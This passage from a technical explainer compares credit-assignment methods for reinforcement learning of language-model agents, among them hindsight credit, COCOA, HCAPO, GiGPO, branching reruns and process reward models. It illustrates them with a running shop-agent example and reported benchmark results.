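| Not phoned | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The agent phoned 20% of all customers but 60% of those who bought. The ratio of the two is 3. By Bayes' rule, this is also the factor by which the call raises the chance of a sale:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} .$$

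Here $h$ is the hindsight probability, the chance that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ given what happened later. The overall success rate is 25% and the ratio for calling is 3, so the success rate after a call is $3 \times 25\% = 75\%$. Not calling has a ratio of $40\%/80\% = 0.5$, so its success rate is 12.5%. The advantage is 50 percentage points for calling and −12.5 points for not calling.

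Counting gives the same answer, since 15 of the 20 phoned customers bought. Bayes' rule adds no information to the table. The ratio becomes more useful when many rewards follow an action. With $x$ for the state, $r(x,a)$ for the average immediate reward and $r^\pi(x)$ for its average under the policy, the advantage is

$$A^\pi(x,a) = r(x,a) - r^\pi(x) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{k \ge 1} \Big( \frac{h_k(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)} - 1 \Big) \gamma^k R_k \Big],$$

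where $X_k$ and $R_k$ are the state and reward $k$ steps later. If reaching $X_k$ reveals nothing about whether the agent took action $a$, the ratio is 1 and the reward drops out. A $3,000 corporate order that had nothing to do with the phone call would then add no noise to the call's credit. The formula also covers actions the agent didn't take, so a single attempt can update all of them.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on three small problems, with 100 runs of each. In the first, an agent could walk along a chain of states or jump directly to the goal. Hindsight credit helped it learn to jump, especially when it rarely tried jumping. In the second, the first choice decided the final reward, but the states in between looked identical. A critic that relied on predictions from those states couldn't learn the task. Waiting for the full return worked but was noisy, while the hindsight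 method handled both problems. The third was a one-step choice between two overlapping reward distributions. Hindsight helped there too, but the version that used later states failed when the agent couldn't tell those states apart.

A second version uses the total return $Z$ instead of later states and scores the agent's action as $\big(1 - \pi/h\big)Z$. The proof requires that every possible return could have followed every action. When that fails, the method can train the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose, as before, that raising a price always yields a profit of $10,400 and leaving it alone yields $10,000. Each profit can follow only one action, so $h = 1$. If the agent already raises the price nine times in ten, raising it gets a score of $0.1 \times 10{,}400 = 1{,}040$ and leaving it alone gets $0.9 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}000$. The average update then pushes the agent away from the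 more profitable choice.

Hindsight probabilities usually have to be estimated, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a supervised learning task, in which a model predicts the action taken between an earlier state and a later one, but leaves open how to learn it efficiently from limited data. The correct probabilities also change as the agent improves. Suppose the agent starts phoning 60% of customers, and the success rates stay at 75% with a call and 12.5% without. Half of all customers now buy, and 90% of the buyers got a call, so the correct ratio is 1.5. An outdated model that still gives 60% would produce a ratio of 1, and the call would seem irrelevant.

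### Removing luck from the baseline

Later events can also show how lucky an attempt was. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did. Once Alice knows how good Megan is, she can see that a win was likely anyway, so she learns little from it.

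The method therefore adds later information to the baseline. Suppose a rival closes in half of all quarters, and each closure adds $2,000 to the shop's profit that quarter. The agent raises its price in half of all quarters, and each increase adds $400. The ordinary baseline is the average profit, $11,200. The hindsight baseline is $12,200 if the rival closed and $10,200 if it didn't.

| Price | Rival | Profit | Score with ordinary baseline | Score with hindsight baseline |
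|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Closed | $12,400 | +$1,200 | +$200 |
| Raised | Stayed open | $10,400 | −$800 | +$200 |
| Unchanged | Closed | $12,000 | +$800 | −$200 |
| Unchanged | Stayed open | $10,000 | −$1,200 | −$200 |

Both baselines are right on average, but the hindsight baseline gives the correct advantage in every quarter. This works only if the later information $\Phi$ is independent of the action, given the state before it. Suppose instead that the shop's own price cut drove the rival out of business. Adjusting for the closure would then remove the price cut's benefit from its credit. If the closure completely revealed the agent's action, the baseline would equal the average profit after that action, and the action's average score would be zero.

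In practice, a network extracts $\Phi$ from the whole record. Training rewards the network when $\Phi$ helps predict the return and penalizes it when a second network can use $\Phi$ to guess the action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when $\Phi$ is truly independent of the action, the baseline adds no bias and the variance of the advantage estimate never increases.

One test of the counterfactual method used a grid world where the agent first picks up a key, then collects ten apples, and finally opens a door for 1 point if it has the key. In the noisy version, the apples in each attempt are randomly worth either 1 point each or 10 points each, so luck can change the total by 90 points, while the key changes it by 1. A standard actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, whereas the counterfactual method learned to do so quickly and consistently. In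 another test, agents faced several tasks whose steps and rewards were mixed together. The counterfactual method solved all of them within 500 million steps, but the actor-critic still failed the tasks with small rewards after 2 billion.

Independence is hard to enforce exactly. In a simple choice problem with very little noise, the counterfactual method did worse than ordinary training, because some information about the action leaked into $\Phi$ and the agent treated part of its own effect as luck. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

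### Would the reward have come anyway?

Hindsight based on later states can credit an action for rewards it didn't affect if those states record the action. Suppose the shop's records always show which supplier the agent chose. Any later state then reveals the supplier, so every later reward, including the unrelated corporate order, would seem to depend on that choice. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, state-based hindsight reduces to REINFORCE. This is a serious problem for language-model agents, whose state usually includes the full history of their actions.

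Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), conditions on the reward instead of the state. For a rewarding outcome $u$, the contribution of action $a$ is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u \text{ occurs later} \mid s,a)}{P(u \text{ occurs later} \mid s)} - 1 ,$$

provided $u$ can occur at most once. Suppose the shop earns a $200 bonus for punctual deliveries 90% of the time with supplier A and 30% with supplier B, and the agent picks each half the time. The bonus arrives 60% of the time overall, so A's contribution is $0.9/0.6 - 1 = +0.5$ and B's is −0.5. The corporate order is equally likely with either supplier, so both contributions to it are zero.

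These contributions describe what usually happens from a given state. Despite the paper's title, they don't show whether this particular bonus would have arrived with the other supplier. Meulemans and colleagues mention a further step, holding fixed the outside events of a particular run, but leave it for future work.

One test of COCOA used a one-dimensional version of the key-and-door task, with 100 steps between the key and the treasure. Given exact contributions, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as quickly as a method with perfect action values. State-based hindsight barely beat REINFORCE. COCOA also learned fastest when neural networks had to estimate the contributions. As the distance between key and door increased, the other methods performed worse, while COCOA's performance remained roughly stable.

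This works only if the method can tell different rewards apart. When the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple, the version of COCOA that used only the reward's value did noticeably worse, while a version that learned to recognize the rewarding object was unaffected. The opposite problem arises if almost every reward is unique. A quarterly profit of $10,803.17 may occur only once, and then it identifies the agent's actions as completely as a detailed state would.

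In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in COCOA: it doesn't apply hindsight to the reward that arrives in the same step as an action, so noise in that reward directly affects the action's credit. In their test task, only the first of 50 steps matters, and it changes the final reward by 0.04. Most of the other rewards are random, at either −0.08 or +0.12. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than their corrected method, R-HCA.

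The same study compared hindsight with an ordinary critic in a game about catching a falling fruit. The agent's paddle froze after a set number of steps, and random rewards arrived until the fruit landed. With strong noise and a paddle that froze after 4 of the 39 steps, the critic failed almost completely and R-HCA did well. With weaker noise, the critic was best at nearly every setting. The critic also did much better in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game with frequent feedback. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this game's rewards depend on too many things at once for a hindsight model to identify the responsible action. A shop's profit probably depends on too many things as well.

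### Hindsight for language-model agents

A language-model agent can write almost anything at each turn, so a separate model that predicts its actions would be difficult to train. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used the agent's own model instead. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures how likely the model now considers each action. Let $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ be that score, averaged over the action's tokens. The estimated ratio is

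$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left( \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)},\; C_{\min},\; C_{\max} \right),$$

where the clipping limits $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$ prevent extreme values. HCAPO multiplies the reward by this ratio, standardizes the result and adds it to the usual GRPO score.

The hindsight ratio should divide an action's probability given the known outcome by its ordinary probability in the same situation. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose an attempt consists of choosing a product and confirming the order. Knowing the outcome raises the model's probability of choosing the right product from 20% to 60%, a true ratio of 3. The probability of confirming the order is 90% either way, a true ratio of 1. The average hindsight score is 75%, so HCAPO gives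 the decisive product choice a ratio of 0.8 and the routine confirmation a ratio of 1.2. HCAPO reduces the effect of this error by removing negative hindsight scores from successful attempts.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate on the shopping website WebShop from GRPO's 66.1% to 73.8%. In the household game ALFWorld, the rate rose from 77.6% to 91.4%, and to 96.9% when Tan and colleagues also spread credit across neighboring steps. The *VETTA* paper reports slightly higher WebShop results for its own method and for GiGPO with a model of the same size, although the experiments may differ in other ways.

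Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model about the ending. They assume that an action always leads to the same next state $s'$, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. If $\Phi(s)$ is that chance, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)} .$$

The credit is the logarithm of this ratio. $\Phi$ is also the value function of a task with a pass-or-fail reward, so under these assumptions an accurate critic could supply everything needed for hindsight credit assignment.

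GraphHCA estimates $\Phi$ without a critic by merging identical states across a group of attempts into one map. Suppose eight attempts reach the same web page. Four open product A, and three of those succeed. The other four open product B, and one succeeds. Ignoring a small discount for longer routes, $\Phi$ is 50% for the page, 75% for A and 25% for B. Opening A gets a credit of $\ln 1.5 = +0.41$ and opening B gets $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The attempt that opened A and failed still gets positive credit for opening A. GraphHCA then standardizes these credits across the actions taken from the same page and adds them to the GRPO score.

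On ALFWorld, GraphHCA's success rate was up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than that of the best other method with step-level credit. The second figure better measures what GraphHCA itself adds, because the first includes the gain that any reasonable step-level credit would bring. GraphHCA also had the best results on WebShop and a small version of Sokoban. Zhu and colleagues point out that it needs no extra pass through the model, while HCAPO's credit calculation took about 10 seconds, the longest of the methods they compared.

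These benchmarks suit GraphHCA because their pages and rooms recur. At a state that only one attempt visits, the step-level credit is zero and only the GRPO score remains. A real shop would rarely return to exactly the same stock, prices and customer messages. The formula also fails when chance affects the outcome, because a step's credit then includes luck, as with AgentPRM's measure of progress. For example, switching to a usually reliable supplier would get heavy blame if that supplier happened to fail.

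### Simulating other choices

The counterfactual Shapley method of Li and colleagues looks back by simulating a finished attempt with a selection of its actions replaced. Each simulated outcome can contribute to the credit of all $T$ actions at once:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{z} \kappa_t(z)\, \big[ Y - Y_z \big].$$

$Y$ is the real outcome, and $Y_z$ is the outcome when selection $z$ is replaced. The weight $\kappa_t(z)$ is positive if $z$ includes action $t$ and negative if it doesn't. In the earlier example, a typo and an unread email together cost the shop $1,000, and replacing either or both would have avoided the loss. The weights for the typo are $\tfrac12$ when only the typo is replaced, $-\tfrac12$ when only the unread email is replaced, and $\tfrac12$ when both are replaced. The typo's credit is therefore $-500 + 500 - 500 = -\$500$, as before.

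Li and colleagues report that, in the test that separates skill from luck, none of the prominent earlier methods they examined assigned credit as they thought it should be assigned. Ordinary PPO, REINFORCE, RUDDER, hindsight credit assignment, counterfactual credit assignment, COCOA and the other methods they compared either took much longer to learn than the new method or failed to learn. Part of the gain came from a second component, which chooses stretches of past attempts to train on according to their causal importance. Removing either component hurt the results. The environments were small enough to list every state in a table, and none of the tests involved language-model agents.

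### When success and the action share a cause

The phone-call example assumed that the agent chose customers at random. Suppose instead that the agent's memory file identifies 20 regular customers, and the agent phones exactly those 20. Regulars buy 75% of the time and others 12.5% of the time, with or without a call. The table of 100 enquiries stays the same. The ratio is still 3 and correctly predicts that phoned customers will buy more often, even though the calls had no effect.

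If the hindsight model is also given the memory file, it compares regulars only with other regulars. The agent phones all of them, so the ratio is 1 and the calls get no credit. That is correct here, but the ratio would also be 1 if the calls were essential. As in the hidden-coin example, we can't tell from the log whether the calls matter, because it includes no regulars who weren't phoned.

In principle, giving the hindsight model everything the policy received rules out hidden causes, as a complete log does. But when histories are long, the model has to generalize from similar cases, which may differ in some detail that influenced both the action and the result. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) makes the related point that credit often has to be judged from a single sampled trajectory, even though credit should also reflect what could have happened in other trajectories.

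*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to handle unrecorded causes. The software records what the agent intends to do, then sometimes makes it do something else. The unrecorded cause influences the intention, so comparing cases with the same intention removes that influence. The shop could cancel a random half of the agent's planned calls and compare sales, but it would lose some sales if the calls help.

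### When the model already knows the ending

HCAPO may also credit actions that fit a successful ending but did not help produce it. A hindsight model trained on past attempts learns how often the agent took each action before successes and failures, but HCAPO's model only rates how well an action fits a successful ending it is given. If the ending shows a purchase of a red mug, the model will rate a search for "red mug" as likely because the words match. If a customer buys after an apology, it will rate the apology as likely even if the customer had already decided to buy.

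We can partly check hindsight probabilities by averaging them over all endings, weighted by how likely each ending is. The result must equal the action's ordinary probability. In the phone-call table, the agent phoned 60% of the customers who bought and 6.7% of those who didn't. These groups make up 25% and 75% of customers, so the weighted average is 20%, which matches the agent's overall rate of phoning. Suppose a language model puts the probability of a call at 60% when told that the customer bought and at 30% when told that the customer didn't. The weighted average is then 37.5%, so these can't be the correct hindsight probabilities for an agent that phones 20% of customers. HCAPO doesn't make this comparison, because it scores actions only against the successful ending.

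Passing the check wouldn't prove that the call caused the sale, since the regular-customer example passes it too. HCAPO's higher success rates don't prove that the actions it credits caused the successes, because extra credit for plausible actions in successful attempts could speed up learning even if many of those actions were unnecessary. A replay audit, covered under "Scoring individual steps with a model", tests HCAPO-style scores more directly. To find out whether an action was necessary, a developer has to return to the moment before it and let the agent do something else.

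## Comparing actions by rerunning from the same point

The most direct way to measure an action's credit is to save the moment before it, run the agent forward several times with the action and several times with an alternative, and compare the average outcomes. With $K$ runs of each, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau^{a}_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau^{a'}_k).$$

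Suppose the shop's agent is working in a simulator and phones a customer, who then buys. A developer returns to the moment before the call and runs eight continuations with the call and eight with an email instead. The customer buys in six of the runs with a call and three of those with an email, so the call's estimated credit is 37.5 percentage points. This avoids the problem with regular customers, because both sets of runs start from the same customer in the same state. But the gap could still be due to chance. If the call and the email each led to a sale half the time, a gap at least this large would appear in about 21% of such comparisons.

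### Rerunning a chain of reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is the easiest case, since the state is almost entirely text: the problem and whatever the model has written so far. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, cut a solution off after each reasoning step, fed the partial text back to the model and let it finish $K$ times, usually nine. The share of correct answers estimates the value at that point,

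$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t),$$

where $\eta_k$ is one continuation. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step gets a credit of 0.56. The continuations from before the step begin with whatever the model would normally write there, so the reference is the policy's usual mix of next steps. VinePPO uses the continuations only to measure values and doesn't train on them.

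Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried. Each of its training rounds took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and up to twice as long with the large one. But it needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one.

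In the same experiment, PPO's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training, even though its explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. A critic can probably predict returns well by telling easy problems from hard ones, but assigning credit requires comparing steps within the same problem.

### The cost of branching

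This method takes far more compute for agents. Running eight continuations from each of 50 turns adds 400 partial runs for one trajectory. Continuations from early turns are nearly full length and those from late turns are short, so the total is about 200 complete attempts. For a software task with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, assigning credit within a single attempt would take more than 30 million tokens.

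A developer can use fewer runs by branching at only a few turns. In *Branching Policy Optimization*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) first run one complete attempt, then return to the $M$ turns where the model's choice of action was most uncertain. At each of these turns, the agent tries $K-1$ other actions and runs each one to the end. This takes $1 + M(K-1)$ runs, so five branch points with four actions each take 16 runs, as many as a GRPO group of 16. An action's credit is its return minus the average return of the other actions at the same branch point.

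Comparisons from a shared starting point are less noisy because they exclude everything that happened earlier. He and colleagues prove that the variance of the credit falls by

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V^\pi(s_t)\big).$$

Suppose half of all attempts reach a promising state with a 90% chance of success, and the other half reach a poor one with a 10% chance. The total variance of the outcome is 0.25, and the difference between the two states accounts for 0.16 of it. Comparing attempts only within a state removes that 0.16, which is 64% of the total variance.

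On WebShop, ALFWorld and the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the method raised success rates by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points over GRPO and a similar method, using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each method used the same number of runs. However, comparing actions at a branch point can't show whether earlier turns were good, because all the branches share those turns. He and colleagues pass some of the credit back to them, but the credits at a branch point always add up to zero, so the credit passed back averages zero whether or not the earlier turns were good.

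### Reusing attempts that reached the same state

GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, and some of them pass through the same state by chance. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences instead of new runs. Their method, GiGPO, collects every step at which the agent saw the same state $\tilde{s}$. It then compares the discounted returns $R_t$ that followed:

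$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}\{R \text{ at } \tilde{s}\}}{F}, \qquad A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t .$$

$A^E$ is the usual GRPO score for the whole attempt, $\omega$ is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1, and $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1.

In their WebShop example, one attempt opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another clicks through to the next page and fails. Suppose success earns 10 points, each step of delay costs 5%, the right click comes one step before the purchase and the wrong click three steps before it. With $F = 1$, the credits are:

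| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 9.50 | +3.48 |
| Open the wrong product, then go back | 8.57 | +2.55 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −6.02 |

The ranking is correct, but the wrong click still gets substantial positive credit because the agent recovered from it. It scores lower than the right click only because of the small penalty for delay. With more attempts, some that opened the wrong product would fail, and the wrong click would get less credit.

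Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of model, three times each, with eight attempts per task. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO, $F$ = standard deviation | GiGPO, $F = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 | 72.8 | 75.2 |

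The gain seems real. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran both methods on ALFWorld with the smaller model and got 75.8% for GRPO and 85.5% for GiGPO. GiGPO also takes very little extra time, as the grouping and comparison added about half a second to a six-minute training round.

Like GraphHCA, GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states did, partly because an untrained agent wanders in circles. Late in training, most groups of steps taken from the same state contained six to eight steps, about one for each attempt, because the attempts had become alike. If every attempt also takes the same action from that state, there are no different actions to compare, and any differences in credit reflect later choices or luck.

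GiGPO compares logged cases, so it can suffer from confounding that a true rerun avoids. It matches steps by what the agent currently sees, and two attempts can reach the same page after different histories. If the shop's agent signs contracts mainly after checking the supplier's accounts, but the contract page looks the same either way, GiGPO will credit signing with the benefit of the check. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore also groups steps by how much recent history they share. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) instead uses the way states change from step to step to avoid misleading matches.

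### Deciding how far to trust a comparison

Step comparisons often rest on a handful of attempts, so they can be noisier than the score for the whole attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GiGPO's groups but changes the balance between the two scores at each step. Its method, GACA, measures how improbable the model's response was, averaged over its tokens, and divides this by the average for the attempt. If $c_t$ is the result, the credit is

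$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E_t + \lambda_t A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1\}.$$

Step credit makes up all of the credit for a response twice as surprising as average, and 62.5% of the credit for a response half as surprising as average. The idea is that a surprising response probably marks a point where the agent could have done something else. A test on 64 states supports this. When the trained model responded repeatedly to the same state, two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time in the more surprising states and 10.4% of the time in the others.

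The most useful evidence comes from versions of GACA with different weights, all on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Weight on step credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| All | 84.6% |
| Half, the best fixed weight tested | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA's weights | 96.9% |

Mixing the two scores accounts for most of the gain, and adapting the mixture adds 3.8 points. The 3.8-point gain is less certain because the reported spread covers only one trained model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 98.2% on ALFWorld. On WebShop, it reached 81.0% with the smaller model and 83.6% with the larger one.

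We can't use these figures to rank GACA against methods from other papers. GACA's best 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld had trained for 275 updates, while Feng and colleagues stopped at 150. GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld is 86.7% in the original experiments and 93.3% in a later version of the training software with a longer history in the prompt. This difference is larger than many reported gains from new methods.

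Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, adapt group comparison to search agents, which rarely see identical pages. When the agent's record becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. Self-Credit matches cited searches across attempts if they retrieved largely the same documents, then multiplies the whole-attempt score at each cited turn by a weight:

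- In a successful attempt, the weight is highest if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited a matching search. It returns to 1, meaning no extra credit, if a failed attempt cited one too.
- In a failed attempt, the penalty can increase if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited a matching search. Otherwise it stays the same.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit raised accuracy over the untrained agent by 37.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 36.2 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. It beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 and 5.6 points, which is only about seven and five of the test's 83 questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two other tests of research agents.

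Self-Credit measures which searches are associated with success, not what would have happened with a different search. Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the result. This assumption often fails for multi-step questions, where the agent may need one search to find a person's name and another to find their birthplace. The weights are also never negative, so a useful search in a failed attempt is still penalized.

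### Why feeding the text back is not enough

A true rerun needs the same starting point, which is hard to recreate even for pure text. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far. Feeding the text back makes the model recalculate these results, usually alongside a different batch of requests. The computer then adds numbers in a different order and rounds them slightly differently. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and therefore the text that follows.

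Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems with three models of up to 7 billion parameters. At tokens where the model had two close options, Matteson swapped the chosen token for the runner-up and compared the continuations, usually four for each. Matteson calculated every credit estimate three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming from the model's stored results and once by feeding the text back in.

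The two identical passes measured the noise floor, the amount of disagreement when nothing has changed. Among the tokens with a nonzero estimate in at least one pass, 9% to 23% got a different sign in the second pass, counting a change to or from zero. Feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points. Full reversals from positive to negative were much rarer, at 6.2% or less.

The errors seemed to average out to zero, so methods like VinePPO that average over many steps are probably safe. The errors are a bigger problem for picking out the few decisive tokens. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 50 points. In the main test, the selections from the two identical passes shared 84% of their combined tokens, but feeding the text back reduced the overlap to 68%. Software that rounds the same way regardless of the batch eliminated all of these differences, but it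 wouldn't make the estimates precise because new random seeds would still produce different continuations.

Developers can measure a noise floor for agents the same way, by running a branch twice without changing the action. Zhang recommends that every study of this kind report its noise floor. If two sets of eight runs with the same phone call differ by 25 points, the call's 37.5-point advantage over an email looks much less convincing.

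### Which environments can go back

Feeding text back doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the conversation. If a coding agent installed a package and the developer deletes that turn from the record, the package is still on the disk. The alternative action would then benefit from an installation that is missing from the record.

In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) run each attempt in its own virtual machine and save the whole disk after every turn, together with the matching conversation. They forbid background processes so that nothing important exists only in memory. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to continue from saved points in earlier attempts. Across three sets of long coding tasks, its success rate was on average 13.9 points higher than with GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time.

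However, most of SPROUT's improvement in solving tasks comes from advice, in which the model reads the test results of a failed attempt, chooses where to resume and writes the next turn. On the DeepSWE benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of tasks in a single attempt, 49.6% when it could return to a saved point without advice, and 85.8% when advice was added. A success with advice shows that the agent could still recover from that point, but not that the replaced turn caused the failure.

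Some work also depends on running programs, such as an open browser or a debugger. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that if an agent has to relaunch its tools from saved files at every return, it either tries fewer alternatives or uses much more time and memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and running programs together, storing only what changed since the last save. On software tasks, copying the files back and repeating every earlier action took 14.2 seconds per return, while DeltaBox took 1.9 milliseconds. For 400 branches, this cuts the total return time from about an hour and a half to less than a second, so most of the remaining time goes to running the continuations.

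Developers can restore only the parts of an environment that they control. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes restoring a browser with its memory intact but its network connections closed, and warns that what happens next may differ from the original run if outside services are involved.

| Task | What a developer can restore | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | All of the text | Rounding inside the model |
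| Household games and simulated shops | The full state of the simulator | Rounding, and chance unless the random seed is saved |
| Coding in a closed container | Files and, with some tools, running programs | Downloads and outside services |
| Browsing live websites | The browser | The websites and their databases |
| Running a real shop | The agent's notes and its own files | Customers, suppliers, rivals and money already spent |

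The shop's owner can't rerun the quarter with the same customers, because there is no way to make them forget an email. Rerunning it with a language model simulating the customers would give only a model-based guess.

### When no state recurs

Methods that reuse existing attempts don't need to restore an earlier state, but they need matching states. When no states match, GiGPO and GraphHCA use only the GRPO score. GACA instead compares the step's return with the returns of all steps in attempts at the same task. This still gives the step a score, but it no longer compares actions taken in the same situation.

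*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches states only if their text is identical. This works for WebShop pages, ALFWorld rooms and the replies of simulated apps, but a clock in the corner of the shop's dashboard would be enough to make every state unique, so none would match. The paper suggests matching by similar wording or meaning instead, and Feng and colleagues also propose approximate matching.

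A looser match brings back confounding, because any detail the match ignores may have influenced both the action and the result. If the developer removes the date from the shop's records, many more weeks will match, but holiday weeks will then match ordinary ones. This same problem inflated the effect of adverts in the earlier example.

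## Scoring individual steps with a model

A developer can have a model read the record of an agent's work and score each step, even if the agent can't return to an earlier state and no two attempts pass through the same state. Each score is called a step score or process reward, and a model trained to produce them is a process reward model. The shop's agent could get a score for every email without anyone rerunning the quarter. However, it is hard to tell whether the scores measure credit at all.

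### Where step scores come from

Human labels are one source of training data for a model that scores steps. The PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 labelled steps from solutions to mathematics problems, and a developer can train a language model on it to predict the label of a new step.

Step labels for agents are scarcer. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains expert labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts by tool-using agents. A step got +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was harmless exploration and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the mistake. Two experts labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Three leading language models matched the final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps. The models tested labelled too many steps as correct and had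 trouble telling exploration from error.

Errors are also rare, which makes accuracy alone misleading. In a benchmark from *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of roughly 5,000 human-labelled steps by computer-use agents are errors. A model that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time but would find none of the errors.

Even a perfect label measures whether a step was correct, not how much it contributed to the outcome. Fan and colleagues found that 47% of the steps in failed attempts at customer-service tasks were correct. If the shop's agent sends an accurate reply to a customer who has already decided to buy, the reply deserves +1 for correctness but no credit for the sale.

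A developer without labels can prompt a language model to judge each step. A third option is to train a critic that sees the correct answer. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a programming task. The agent gets a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague, who can see the reference code. Ten hidden tests then check whether the agent's function works.

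The critic sees the reference code $c$ and the conversation so far, $o_t$. Its score for a response $a_t$ of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)} ,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which the critic started. Training uses pairs of attempts at the same task and pushes the total score of the better attempt above that of the worse one. The critic therefore learns from outcomes and needs no labelled steps. At each turn the agent then writes 16 candidate responses, the critic ranks them, and training favors responses from the top half over responses from the bottom half.

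| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating its successful attempts | 28.2% |
| Preferring better whole attempts, no step scores | 34.4% |
| Step scores from a critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Step scores from a critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Step scores from the critic without the reference code led to worse results than no step scores. Zhou and colleagues also had an untrained model of the same size judge responses with access to the reference code. This helped a little, but the length and format of a response easily skewed the model's judgments. The trained critic needed plenty of data, and with only 3,000 attempts the method without step scores still did better.

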